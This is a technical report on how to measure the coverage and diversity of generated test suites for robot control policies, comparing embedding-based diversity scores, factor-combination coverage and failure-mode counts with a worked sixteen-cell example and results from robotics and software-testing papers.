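# Measuring the coverage and diversity of generated robot test suites

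## Robot policies, generated test suites and the failures they should reach

A robot test suite is a set of scenes and written instructions on which developers run a robot's control software and judge the outcome. Many developers still build these suites by hand, but programs and language models can now write thousands of simulated scenes in minutes. A suite of ten thousand scenes may cover a wide range of situations or repeat one situation with small changes, such as a slightly different cup position. Researchers in robotics and software testing have proposed several kinds of score to distinguish these cases. Such a score is useful to a developer only if suites that score higher also find more of the failures that matter.

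### Policies, VLAs and rollouts

A policy is the learned controller that turns camera images, the robot's state and an instruction into robot actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of images and text. The policies in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) are typical. Their developers further trained a vision-language model on demonstrations that people recorded over twelve months by steering real robots. The resulting policies predict one second of motion at a time.

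*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the control loop. The network receives the instruction and the first camera image, and predicts how to move and rotate the robot's hand and what to do with the gripper. The robot carries out the movement and the camera takes a new image. The network then predicts the next action from the instruction, both images and its first action. This continues until the robot completes the task or reaches a step limit. One such run in one scene is a rollout, and it ends in success or failure. On a physical robot, a person has to judge whether the rollout succeeded. A simulator computes the physics, renders the camera images and records every object's position, so a program can judge instead.

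Running rollouts takes much longer than generating scenes. Wang and colleagues ran 78,604 rollouts on seven models, which took more than 580 hours of GPU time, or about 27 seconds each. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) uses a language model to generate thousands of scenes within minutes. Developers are therefore limited by the test budget, meaning the number of rollouts allowed.

### Where the scenes come from

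The simplest generator is a random sampler, such as the one in VLATest. It shuffles a database of objects, draws the target and rejects combinations that make the task impossible, such as placing an apple on a ball. Each object gets a random position and orientation at a safe distance from the others. The sampler can then add distractors, change the brightness of the light and shift the camera a little. Wang and colleagues generated 18,604 scenes this way and compared each new scene with the earlier ones to exclude duplicates. They found none, but this is weak evidence that the scenes are diverse. Positions and angles are continuous, so two random draws almost never match exactly, even when the scenes look alike.

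A language model can draft the scene instead. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a theme such as "messy counter" and a catalogue of objects with their dimensions. The model writes a plan that names some objects and the spatial relations between them. A solver turns the relations into coordinates, starting with the surfaces that support other things, and a physics simulation then lets the scene settle under gravity for 300 steps. If an object moves more than about two centimetres, the program sends the model a written error, for example that the apple fell off the plate, and the model revises its plan. These checks test physical validity, so a stable scene passes even if it resembles earlier ones. *SceneSmith* (2026) uses a language model one step earlier. Given a task such as finding a fruit and placing it on the table, the model writes a varied set of scene descriptions,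 and the system builds a room from each.

Search algorithms use the results of earlier rollouts to choose the next scenes. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, explains that if a program instead scatters many objects uniformly over a room, the average distance between them is nearly always close to its expected value. Scenes with everything crammed together or spread far apart therefore hardly ever occur. His review describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps a grid over the properties the tester wants to vary, such as clutter. It perturbs a stored scene at random, runs the policy in the new scene and finds the grid square where the result belongs. It keeps the new scene if that square is empty or if the new scene has a higher objective value than the one stored there. The objective can be how badly the robot performed.

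*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) draws random candidate scenes and at first runs whichever is farthest from all the scenes already run. Once it has recorded both a success and a failure, it trains a small classifier on the results so far and favours candidates that the classifier predicts will fail. It stops after 200 rollouts.

### Factors and cells

A factor is one property of a scene that a tester can vary. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) lists object placement, number of objects, surface texture, lighting and camera pose. The situation space is the set of all combinations of factor values that the tests could contain. Most factors are continuous, so testers usually divide each one into a few levels, and each combination of levels is a cell. (The squares of a MAP-Elites grid are also called cells, but they are defined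 by descriptors, which are measured properties of the scene or the run, instead of factors.) VLATest varies ten factors. Even three levels per factor would give 59,049 cells, and its 18,604 scenes could cover less than a third of them if no two shared a cell.

A situation space also contains only the factors that somebody thought to list. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested a shirt-folding policy from four fixed starting arrangements, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After the laboratory was reorganised, they repeated the test from the same arrangements, and the policy failed all 8 attempts. Presumably something they had not controlled had changed. A coverage figure over the listed factors would have been the same before and after.

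### Why a success rate is not enough

Most robot-learning papers report a success rate, the percentage of rollouts that succeeded, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that they often give little or no information about the starting conditions. In the same shirt-folding work, two policies scored 72% and 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from another. A suite of only those three arrangements would have given both policies a score of 100%, and readers could not have told from the score which arrangements were missing.

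*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that binary scoring over a few physical trials can hide critical failure modes. If a weakness occupies one twentieth of the situation space, fifteen random rollouts will miss it 46% of the time.

A success rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes a bowl-stacking task in which one rollout failed because the robot's arms did not return to their starting pose, though the bowls were stacked correctly. In another, the arms returned but the bowls had tipped over. A failure mode is a group of failures that testers take to share a cause or a kind of wrong behaviour. The sim-to-real paper by Yang and colleagues groups failures by behaviour, into missed grasps, dropped objects, infeasible actions, targets beyond the robot's reach and misread goals. Grouping by cause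 would put all failures caused by dim light together, for example. The two groupings can differ, since dim light can make the robot miss its grasp in one scene and choose the wrong object in another.

### A constructed example

A toy case small enough to check by hand is useful here. Suppose a pick-up task has four factors with two levels each, written as four digits in this order:

- position of the object: near (0) or far (1)
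- light: bright (0) or dim (1)
- camera: standard (0) or shifted (1)
- distractor: none (0) or present (1)

The situation space has sixteen cells, and 0111 means a near object in dim light with a shifted camera and a distractor. Suppose the policy has exactly two failure modes, each defined by its cause. M1 occurs in the four cells where the light is dim and a distractor is present. M2 occurs in the two cells where the object is far, the light is bright and the camera is standard. The policy always fails in these six cells and always succeeds in the other ten. Three suites run five rollouts each.

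| Suite | Scenes | Failed rollouts | Success rate | Modes reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | 2 | 60% | M1 |
| B | 1000, 1001, 0101, 1101, 0000 | 4 | 20% | M1 and M2 |
| C | 0000 twice, 1111 three times | 3 | 40% | M1 |

Suite C produces more failures than A, but the developer learns no more from them about what is wrong, because all three occur in the same scene. Only B reaches both failure modes, although its scenes look more alike on average than A's.

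### Three families of measures

Diversity scores measure how far apart the tests in a suite are, whether or not they cause failures. Many of these scores rely on embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network assigns to images, texts or policy states so that similar items are close together. *Genie Sim 3.0* uses text embeddings to match phrases such as "yellow cube" with objects in its library, but distances between such embeddings can also be used to compare whole scenes.

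Coverage of factor combinations is the share of cells, or of smaller combinations of factor values, that appear in at least one test. The usual version is t-way coverage, which is computed over all value combinations of any t factors. When t = 2, these include dim light with a distractor and dim light without one.

Failure-mode counts give the number of distinct failure modes that the suite has exposed.

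A developer can compute factor coverage and the diversity of scenes or instructions before running any rollouts. These metrics measure inputs and take almost no compute. Counting failure modes requires rollouts because it measures outcomes. Embedding policy states also requires rollouts, since the states do not exist until the policy has run.

A score's name can be a poor guide to whether it measures inputs or outcomes. Kanwal and colleagues report a "trajectory coverage", which they define as the share of reachable object positions that a suite exercises. This score must depend partly on what happens during the rollouts, even though it sounds like an input measure. Their random generator ignores the policy, yet it scores about 86% with one policy and 67% with another. They also report the same coverage over failing rollouts only and the share of objects with at least one failure, both of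 which are outcome measures.

### What it means to track important failures

A measure tracks important failures if it passes three tests:

1. Among suites of equal size, a higher score goes with more distinct failure modes.
2. The measure's ranking of suites also holds for a policy on which nobody tuned the measure.
3. The failures that count towards the result would matter in use.

An outcome measure passes the equal-size test trivially if its score is the number of failure modes found, because the test compares the score with that same number. The interesting questions about such a measure are whether the count is right and whether it carries over to other policies.

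A measure can pass the new-policy test just because the new policy fails in much the same ways as the policy used to tune the measure. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports that policies with different architectures fail in highly correlated ways on its tasks and share their dominant failure modes. All of them had been further trained on DROID, a dataset of real-robot demonstrations, and the paper's hypothesis is that this shared data is the bottleneck. If so, tuning a measure on one of these policies and checking it on another is a weaker test than checking it on a policy with different training data.

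The test about use excludes uninformative failures that a generator can produce in bulk, such as those from asking a robot to balance an apple on a ball, which no robot can do, or placing a pot outside the arm's reach. Nikolaidis opens his review with a more informative failure. A kitchen robot performs well in a user study, but in the user's home the stove is far from the sink. The user forgets to empty the boiling water, and the arm reaches its torque limit and drops the pot. The distance or the full pot alone might have been harmless. A plain count of failure modes ignores both how severe a failure is and how often users would encounter it, which are separate quantities.

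### The trouble with suite size

Suites should be compared at equal size because nearly every quantity of interest grows with the number of tests. In the sixteen-cell example, five scenes drawn at random (with repeats allowed) visit 4.4 cells on average and reach both failure modes 35% of the time. Twenty random scenes visit 11.6 cells on average and reach both modes 93% of the time. If small and large suites were pooled, coverage and the number of failure modes reached would rise together, even though the generator targeted neither.

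In software testing, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs. They measured how much code each suite executed and how many mutants (copies of the program with one small deliberate fault) it caught. For the date library Joda Time, the rank correlation between coverage and faults caught was 0.80 to 0.85 across suites of all sizes, but essentially zero among suites of the same size. The drop was smaller for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents. Its correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and the type of coverage, so coverage was still informative among suites of the same size.

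In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) object to calling suite size a confounder and consider it unrealistic to draw random suites at fixed sizes. They do agree that adding a test can never lower a suite's coverage or the number of faults it detects. Adding a scene can, however, lower the average distance between scenes. In their data, suites that catch every mutant detect more real faults than suites that execute all the code, but they are also much larger, so the raw comparison doesn't show which goal selects better tests.

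In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the Java work with about 101,000 tests written by eleven language models, but found little sign that suite size drives the results. Across the pooled suites, the correlation between the number of tests and the share of mutants caught was about 0.03. I don't expect this to carry over to robots, because most of the language models wrote roughly ten tests per piece of code, and the number varied mainly with what the code needed.

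Robot test suites range from the 80 scene-instruction combinations of the Gemini evaluation to the 18,604 scenes of VLATest. Such large differences in size could easily hide differences in how well a generator chose its scenes.

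## What embedding and visual diversity scores reward

The diversity ranking of two test suites of the same size can reverse depending on how the tester represents the scenes, which network embeds them, and how the metric combines the distances into one number.

### From scenes to a score

The tester renders an image of each scene before the robot moves, or takes the scene's written description. A pretrained network then turns each image or text into an embedding. The network is usually a sentence encoder such as SentenceBERT for text, and often CLIP or DINOv2 for images. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone.

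The next step compares the embeddings in pairs, usually by cosine distance:

d(i, j) = 1 − (eᵢ · eⱼ) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eⱼ‖)

This is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, for example, embed the first overview image of each scene with DINOv2 and average this distance over all pairs. The average is the simplest of four common ways to get a single number for a suite of n tests:

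- Mean pairwise distance is 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs.
- Mean nearest-neighbour distance is (1/n) · Σᵢ minⱼ d(i, j), the average distance from each test to the other test most like it.
- Geometric diversity is ln det K, where K is the n × n matrix of similarities between the tests.
- The Vendi score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n.

Geometric diversity uses a determinant equal to the squared volume of the box that the embeddings span, so similar tests give a flat box and a low score. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, applied it to image classifiers and reported that it correlated positively with the faults found. They take the logarithm because the determinant can be too large for a computer to store. They delete duplicates first because two identical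 embeddings make the volume zero, and they also need fewer tests than features.

Every feature is rescaled so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Doing this separately for each suite would stretch tiny variations to the same range as large ones, so suites being compared should share one scale.

The Vendi score adapts a measure from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of species shares gives an effective number of species. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, replace the species shares with the eigenvalues of K/n, where K is the matrix of pairwise similarities between the n tests. These eigenvalues also add up to 1. The score ranges from 1, when all tests are identical, to n, when all are completely dissimilar and every eigenvalue is 1/n. A score of 12 for 100 scenes means the suite is as diverse as 12 completely dissimilar scenes.

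Friedman and Dieng report that average dissimilarity ranked one molecule generator among the most diverse, but the Vendi score ranked it last. Its molecules were dissimilar on average, but many were exact or near duplicates of each other.

### The scores on the constructed example

In the sixteen-cell example, the natural distance between two scenes is the Hamming distance, the number of digits in which they differ. Defining similarity as 1 minus distance/4 gives the three suites the following scores.

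| Suite | Mean pairwise distance | Mean nearest-neighbour distance | Geometric diversity | Vendi score | Modes reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 2.2 | −1.27 | 3.77 | M1 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.0 | −∞ | 2.65 | M1 and M2 |
| C | 2.4 | 0 | −∞ | 1.96 | M1 |

Mean pairwise distance is the same for A, which has five different scenes, and C, which repeats two. It also ranks B last, although B is the only suite that reaches both failure modes. Each factor adds to the average separately, so the average doesn't depend on which values occur together, but M1 and M2 are both defined by combinations of values. In both A and C, every factor has one value in three scenes and the other value in two, so six of the ten pairs differ in that factor. This is the most possible with five tests, so both suites get the maximum score of 2.4.

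Aghababaeyan and colleagues also tried standard deviation, which gives A and C the same score too. They warn that it can score a set made up of two tight clusters higher than a set in which every input is different.

B loses 0.6 because its camera is always in the standard position. But the failure mode M2 only occurs with the camera in that position, so B scores lower for keeping it there. B contains no duplicates, so its geometric diversity of −∞ also comes from the fixed camera. Its five scenes vary in only three factors, too few for them to span a box with any volume. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a volume of exactly zero is unlikely, but near-dependence between scenes would still lower the score a lot.

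The Vendi score places B between A and C, but this ranking depends on a parameter called the order. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with different orders, and recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. At infinite order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which gives 1.89 for A, 1.67 for C and 1.56 for B. B now scores lower than C, even though C consists entirely of repeated scenes.

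### How task generators have scored their own output

*RoboGen* (2023) is an early system that uses GPT-4 to propose robot tasks and then builds a simulated scene for each. It was designed to train robots rather than test them, but it measures diversity in the way just described. *RoboGen* compared 106 of its tasks with four human-designed benchmarks and with GenSim, another language-model generator.

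One of its measures, Self-BLEU, needs no embedding. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each description against all the others and averages the results. "Put the cup left of the plate" and "put the cup right of the plate" share most of their words, so Self-BLEU treats them as similar, although the robot has to do different things. In every column of the table, lower values mean more diversity. The last three columns are average similarities between embeddings. ViT is an image classifier trained on labelled photographs.

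| Collection | Tasks | Self-BLEU | SentenceBERT (text) | ViT (image) | CLIP (image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGen | 106 | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.193 | 0.762 |
| Behavior-100 | 100 | 0.299 | 0.210 | 0.389 | 0.833 |
| RLBench | 106 | 0.317 | 0.200 | 0.375 | 0.864 |
| Meta-World | 50 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.517 | 0.867 |
| ManiSkill2 | 20 | 0.674 | 0.194 | 0.332 | 0.828 |
| GenSim | 70 | 0.378 | 0.288 | 0.717 | 0.932 |

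RoboGen comes first in every column. ManiSkill2 is last by a wide margin on Self-BLEU but second on all three embedding scores, presumably because its descriptions use repetitive wording for tasks that differ in content. The collections also differ in size, which affects Self-BLEU in particular because each added description gives the others more text to match.

In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) also found that diversity scores for wording and meaning can differ. Their instruction sets had similar CLIP and BERT diversity but differed in BLEU diversity and in how often robots succeeded.

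A later comparison casts doubt on the text scores. In *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) used four text encoders to score RoboGen, GenSim and a third generator, BBSEA. BBSEA was the most diverse under three of the encoders and GenSim under the fourth. The results differed more for single groups of tasks. Many of BBSEA's drawer tasks have almost the same description, such as "open the drawer using handle". Of the eight groups, the drawer tasks were the least diverse according to MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, and the most diverse according to Llama-3.1-70B.

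Chen and colleagues also measured diversity in the robots' motion. They trained a network to predict what happens next in recorded runs, because varied runs should be hard to predict from a few examples. After training on ten episodes, the prediction error was 16 for RoboGen's table-top tasks and 562 for BBSEA's. All of RoboGen's runs for a given task started from the same initial state, so the runs were easy to predict even when the task descriptions were varied.

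### The encoder and the camera

Similarity scores also depend on the image encoder. In RoboGen's table, the ViT similarities range from 0.19 to 0.72 and the CLIP similarities for the same images from 0.76 to 0.93. A mean similarity of 0.8 would therefore be very high for ViT and fairly low for CLIP. Friedman and Dieng note more generally that every set looks diverse if the similarity function is too sensitive, and none does if it is insensitive.

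Encoders also differ in which changes they respond to. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) rotated images and measured how quickly their embeddings became less similar to the original's. Similarity fell fastest for DINOv2 and stayed higher for SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. *PoseBench* (2026) measured how well embeddings rank images by object pose, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On real images, DINOv2 scored 0.74, CLIP 0.63 and a ViT trained on labelled images 0.57. A suite that varies mainly in object orientation would probably score as more diverse with DINOv2 than with CLIP.

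Camera position can matter as much as scene content. *Beyond Resolution* (2026) rendered a backpack at five camera distances, keeping the viewing direction, light and background fixed. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, similarity to the reference image fell below 0.8 at each of the other four distances. A generator could therefore raise its diversity score by changing only the camera's distance from a single scene.

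This effort would sometimes be worthwhile. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which changes only the robot's hardware setup, changing the camera's placement hurt VLA performance more than any other change. But in the RoboLab experiments, Yang and colleagues found that success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its usual pose, while the policies tolerated more movement of the external camera. Diversity scores are normally computed from an external view, so they can be high because of camera movements that the policy handles well, and moving the wrist camera doesn't change them.

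### Irrelevant and impossible variation

A new tabletop texture changes a large part of the image without changing the task. Yang and colleagues tried ten background textures and four table textures on two basic tasks, and success fell by less than 5%. With different shadows, colour temperatures and light intensities, the policies still succeeded 90 to 100% of the time. A suite of such variations could have a high visual diversity score and reveal almost no failures.

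LIBERO-PRO shows the same contrast on a larger scale. It takes the simulated household tasks of LIBERO, a standard benchmark, and changes one factor at a time. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports its results for six published VLAs. Most of them still do well when objects look different or the instruction is reworded, but they average between 0% and 11% success when objects change places or the task changes. OpenVLA, one of the six, averages 52% over the whole benchmark but solves none of the tests that move objects or change the task.

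In a manual check of 155 RoboGen tasks, 13 had incorrect scenes. In one, the robot had to load paper into a printer whose 3D model had no movable tray. Chen and colleagues also found that RoboGen's objects often collided when the simulator loaded them, leaving a clutter that was hard to recognise. Such scenes still have embeddings, and if they look unusual, they will raise the average distance. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge that random noise can get a high Vendi score, and recommend pairing it with a measure of quality. For a robot suite, this means removing impossible scenes before measuring diversity.

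### Why a few centimetres may not show

The opposite error is perhaps more serious for manipulation, where moving an object slightly can make a robot miss its grasp. Suppose the camera shows a table one metre wide in an image 224 pixels across. Moving a cup two centimetres shifts it by about 4.5 pixels. Many image encoders divide the picture into patches 14 or 16 pixels wide, so the cup may stay mostly within the same few of the roughly 200 patches. A different tablecloth changes most of the patches. The network then condenses all of them into one vector for the whole scene.

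An encoder's training can add to the problem. Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-DIFT*, argue that learning to recognise objects reliably tends to make encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 less sensitive to the small offsets that decide whether a gripper makes contact. They compared each encoder's features at five points on the surface of one object. The average similarity was 0.78 for DINOv3 and 0.72 for SigLIP, against 0.48 for their own encoder, which they built from an image-generating model to preserve such detail. They then trained the same type of policy on each encoder in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. On insertion tasks, which need precise alignment, the policy succeeded 17% of the time with DINOv3, 6% with SigLIP and 46% with their encoder.

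*The Temporal Trap* (2025) reports a related observation from a real robot pushing a T-shaped block. Most video frames of the robot's last, very small adjustments had features that clustered together. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a plot of the main directions of variation, and small differences may still appear in the other directions. Neither paper measured how far the embedding of the whole image moved when an object was moved by a known distance, which a tester would need to know.

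The encoder may still capture the position information. Singh and Kanjilal trained a small network to locate objects from DINOv3's patch features, and its median error was under 3 mm, even in layouts that were not in its training data. So the patch features can contain fine detail that barely affects the cosine distance between two whole-scene vectors. In simulation, a tester can avoid the problem by comparing the recorded object positions instead.

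### Spread within a suite and distance from the training data

All four scores compare the tests only with each other, so a given suite of initial images gets the same score for every policy. A different quantity is how far each test lies from what the policy was trained on:

D(x) = min d(x, t), taken over all training scenes t

A test's distance from the training demonstrations should predict failure, because a policy has had little chance to learn what to do in situations unlike those it was trained on. Spread has no such link to failure, since tests can be far apart while each lies close to some part of a broad training set, or close together in a region the training data never covered.

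Singh and Kanjilal's tests show how a policy's success can fall as the target object is moved farther from its usual place. LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations of each task, all in almost the same layout. Singh and Kanjilal moved the target object and ran π0.5, a widely used VLA, for 200 episodes per setting. It succeeded about 60% of the time at 14 cm, between 7% and 11% at 28 cm, and never at 35 cm. Their own policy, trained on demonstrations with randomly rearranged objects, still succeeded in 86.5% of episodes at 28 cm. The scenes were equally far from the original layout for both policies, but much closer to the second policy's training data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training data, because their policy also receives an explicit list of object positions, and it comes from a company evaluating its own product.

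Distance can also mislead. In the last step of the displacement test, at 35 cm in one direction, the object was out of the robot's reach in five of the ten tasks, so some of those failures are not evidence about the policy. Distance also has the same problems as the embedding it is based on. If D(x) uses whole-image vectors, a new tablecloth can again raise it more than a displaced cup does. Many developers can't compute D(x) because they don't have the training data of the policies they test.

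Even an accurate distance predicts failures better than it predicts distinct failure modes. Suppose the developers had trained the toy policy only in cell 0000. Its failure rate would then rise with distance from that cell, from none at distance 0 to one of four cells at distance 1, two of six at distance 2, two of four at distance 3 and the only cell at distance 4. Yet suite B, which reaches both modes, has the lowest average distance from the training cell, at 1.6, against 2.4 for A and C. The two cells of M2 are one and two steps from the training cell, so a generator that always chose the most distant scenes would keep finding M1.

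## How factor-combination coverage is counted and when it saturates

Factor coverage records which factor values occur together, unlike the diversity scores. The tester writes each test as a row of values, one per factor, and counts how many of the possible combinations appear in at least one row.

### From single values to whole cells

The result depends on t, the number of factors in a combination. Single-factor coverage (t = 1) is the share of individual levels that appear in the suite, such as dim light or a far object. Pairwise coverage (t = 2) is the share of all pairs of levels from two different factors. In full-grid coverage a combination fixes every factor, so it is a cell. For d factors with k levels each, the number of possible combinations is

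N(t) = C(d, t) · kᵗ

where C(d, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of d. Each test contains C(d, t) of these combinations.

For the full grid, coverage is the number of cells reached divided by kᵈ. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl use this formula for image classifiers in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. Their factors are the d numbers into which a network compresses each image, rather than a list written by hand. They divide the range of each number into k parts that hold equal shares of a reference set, such as the training images.

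The three suites of the constructed example score as follows.

| Suite | Single levels | Pairs | Triples | Cells | Modes reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 32 | 5 of 16 | M1 |
| B | 7 of 8 | 17 of 24 | 16 of 32 | 5 of 16 | M1 and M2 |
| C | 8 of 8 | 12 of 24 | 8 of 32 | 2 of 16 | M1 |

Suite A is a covering array, a small set of tests that contains every combination of t levels at least once. A two-way array covers all pairs of levels and leaves the remaining factors unconstrained (*TestifAI*, 2026). The smallest two-way array for four two-level factors has five tests.

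A two-way array is certain to reach M1, because M1 needs only one pair (dim light and a distractor). M2 needs a triple (a far object, bright light and the standard camera) that is among the twelve A lacks. Covering all 32 triples takes eight tests, such as the eight cells with an even number of 1s. These include 0101, where M1 occurs, and 1001, where M2 occurs, so these eight rollouts are certain to reach both modes.

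B covers less than A at t = 1, 2 and 3, and ties with it on cells, yet only B reaches both modes. A misses M2 partly by chance. If the tester swapped the labels 0 and 1 at random within each factor of A, the new suite would still cover every pair and would contain the M2 triple with probability 5/8. Five scenes drawn at random, with repeats allowed, reach M2 49% of the time. Pairwise coverage therefore improves the odds of catching a three-factor failure but doesn't guarantee it.

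The guarantee also depends on what the tester counts as one factor. *M³-Test* (2026), which is about models that answer questions on images, points out that if image variant and text variant are the only two factors, two-way coverage requires every image variant with every text variant. Splitting each variant into a type of change and a strength allows smaller suites with weaker guarantees. In the toy case, if the tester merges position and light into one factor with four levels, M2 becomes a pair (far-and-bright with the standard camera), and any suite with full pairwise coverage will reach it. Suite A then has only 14 of the 20 pairs, so its pairwise coverage falls from 100% to 70% even though its scenes have not changed.

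### How fast the grid grows

For the ten factors of VLATest, the numbers of combinations are:

| Levels per factor | Pairs | Triples | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 960 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 405 | 3,240 | 59,049 |
| 5 | 1,125 | 15,000 | 9,765,625 |

At 27 seconds per rollout, running every cell of the five-level grid once would take more than eight years on one machine. An eleventh factor would multiply the number of cells by five. The number of pairs grows much more slowly, and one ten-factor test covers 45 of them, so testers settle for a small t.

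Pairwise selection saves little when there are few factors with many levels, because the suite needs a separate test for every feasible combination of the two factors with the most levels. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) built instructions for a simulated kitchen from three factors: an action template such as "put ⟨object⟩ on ⟨destination⟩", an object and a destination. All combinations gave 234 candidate instructions, and pairwise selection reduced these only to 90.

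### Situation coverage and the uniformity assumption

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed this kind of counting for autonomous robots. Software testers traditionally count the lines of code or written requirements their tests exercise. Situation coverage instead measures how much of the range of external situations the tests have put the robot in. If a robot's code contains nothing to handle some situation, counting executed code can't reveal the gap.

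Their worked example is a self-driving car. A junction can have a road in each of four compass directions, which gives 15 possible shapes, and the car can meet four types of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. Testing each shape and each type at least once means covering 15 + 4 = 19 items. Testing every type at every shape means covering 15 × 4 = 60 combinations.

A tester can count a combination of factors as covered either before or after the run. Before the run, the map only has to contain a lorry and a T-junction. After the run, the combination counts only if the car met a lorry at a T-junction. Alexander and colleagues consider the second method more powerful but harder to satisfy, because the tester has to predict what will happen. The equivalent for a robot arm would be to count a distractor only if the arm had to reach around it.

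Testing each factor combination once is enough only if the robot behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, in every situation that shares the combination. Alexander and colleagues call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis, and their own example shows how it can be false. Suppose the car ignores the length of other vehicles and turns across a lorry that is still clearing the junction. The fault appears only when the lorry arrives from the north and the car from the east, and perhaps only at certain speeds. The combinations do not specify directions or speeds, so a tester can cover all sixty without seeing the fault.

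Wang and colleagues took scenes in which a robot policy had succeeded and multiplied the light intensity by up to 20. With less than 2.5 times the normal light, the policies still succeeded in about 70% of these scenes, but above 7.5 times, they succeeded in fewer than half. A tester using only two levels, normal and bright, would put both ranges in the same cell.

A policy can also both succeed and fail in the same cell for no visible reason. In Singh and Kanjilal's displacement test, π0.5 succeeded about 60% of the time with the object 14 cm from its usual place. A single rollout there would probably succeed, and the tester would mark the cell as covered and passed. With five independent rollouts, the chance of seeing no failure falls to 8%. Alexander and colleagues suggest filling each cell perhaps ten times with runs that differ at random in everything else. They also propose planting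 known faults in the robot and checking whether coverage-guided tests find them. Later experiments at York did this.

### A coverage score that reached 100%

Wang and colleagues computed a coverage score for the scenes that VLATest generated. They called it trajectory coverage, a term from autonomous driving research that FATE-VLA also uses. Their version counts the different target-object positions in the suite, relative to the size of the table, so in this report's terms it is single-factor coverage with many levels. They concluded from a score of 1.00 that their scenes were sufficient.

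The paper does not give the number of cells, but its results nearly fix it. Ten scenes can't occupy more than ten cells, so a score of 0.10 from ten scenes rules out grids of more than about 105 cells. If there are 100 equal cells and each scene places the object at random, the expected coverage after n scenes is

1 − (1 − 1/100)ⁿ

The last column below comes from this formula and is not part of the VLATest paper.

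| Scenes | Coverage over the four tasks | Expected from random placement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Chance alone would move the middle value by about 0.03 from one suite to the next, and all four tasks are within that distance of 0.634. The number of scenes is therefore enough to predict the score. With 1,000 scenes, random placement has a more than 99% chance of filling all 100 cells. Once they are full, the score can't rise further, whatever scenes the tester adds.

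Those 1,000 scenes per task all had the default light and camera, and changing either does not affect the position score. Across the seven policies, 1,434 rollouts succeeded. Wang and colleagues repeated each successful rollout three times with randomly changed light, and on average 878 still succeeded. When they instead turned the camera by up to 5 degrees and moved it by up to 5 cm, 488 still succeeded.

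Some of these losses may be due to chance, because the scenes were chosen after a policy had succeeded in them once, and the paper reports no repeat under unchanged conditions. But chance can't explain much of the loss on the task of moving one object near another, where 403 of 423 successes were repeated after the light changed and only 114 after the camera changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their metric may not be the best and call it a pragmatic choice, since the field had no established alternative.

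Higher values of t do not remove the problem, because the same formula applies to them. If a generator draws every factor independently and all k levels are equally likely, the expected t-way coverage of n scenes is

1 − (1 − 1/kᵗ)ⁿ

With ten factors at three levels, 20 random scenes cover about 90% of the pairs and 53% of the triples. With 200 scenes, both figures exceed 99.9%, although the scenes cover only 0.3% of the possible combinations of all ten factors. Pairwise coverage therefore cannot distinguish two random suites of several hundred scenes.

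The score is more informative when factors are divided into fine levels, when the budget is a few dozen rollouts (as in most physical trials), or when the generator does not draw factors independently. For example, a language model asked for a "messy counter" will probably combine many distractors with kitchen objects but seldom with toys, and pairwise coverage would show the missing pairs. Covering arrays are also most useful at small budgets, because they reach full coverage in fewer rollouts than random sampling needs to get close.

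### Which t is enough for robot policies

According to *TestifAI*, combinatorial testing assumes that low-order interactions trigger most failures. The assumption comes from ordinary software. In the early 2000s, Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reviewed failure reports for several kinds of program. Most failures needed only one or two parameters to take particular values, and none needed more than six.

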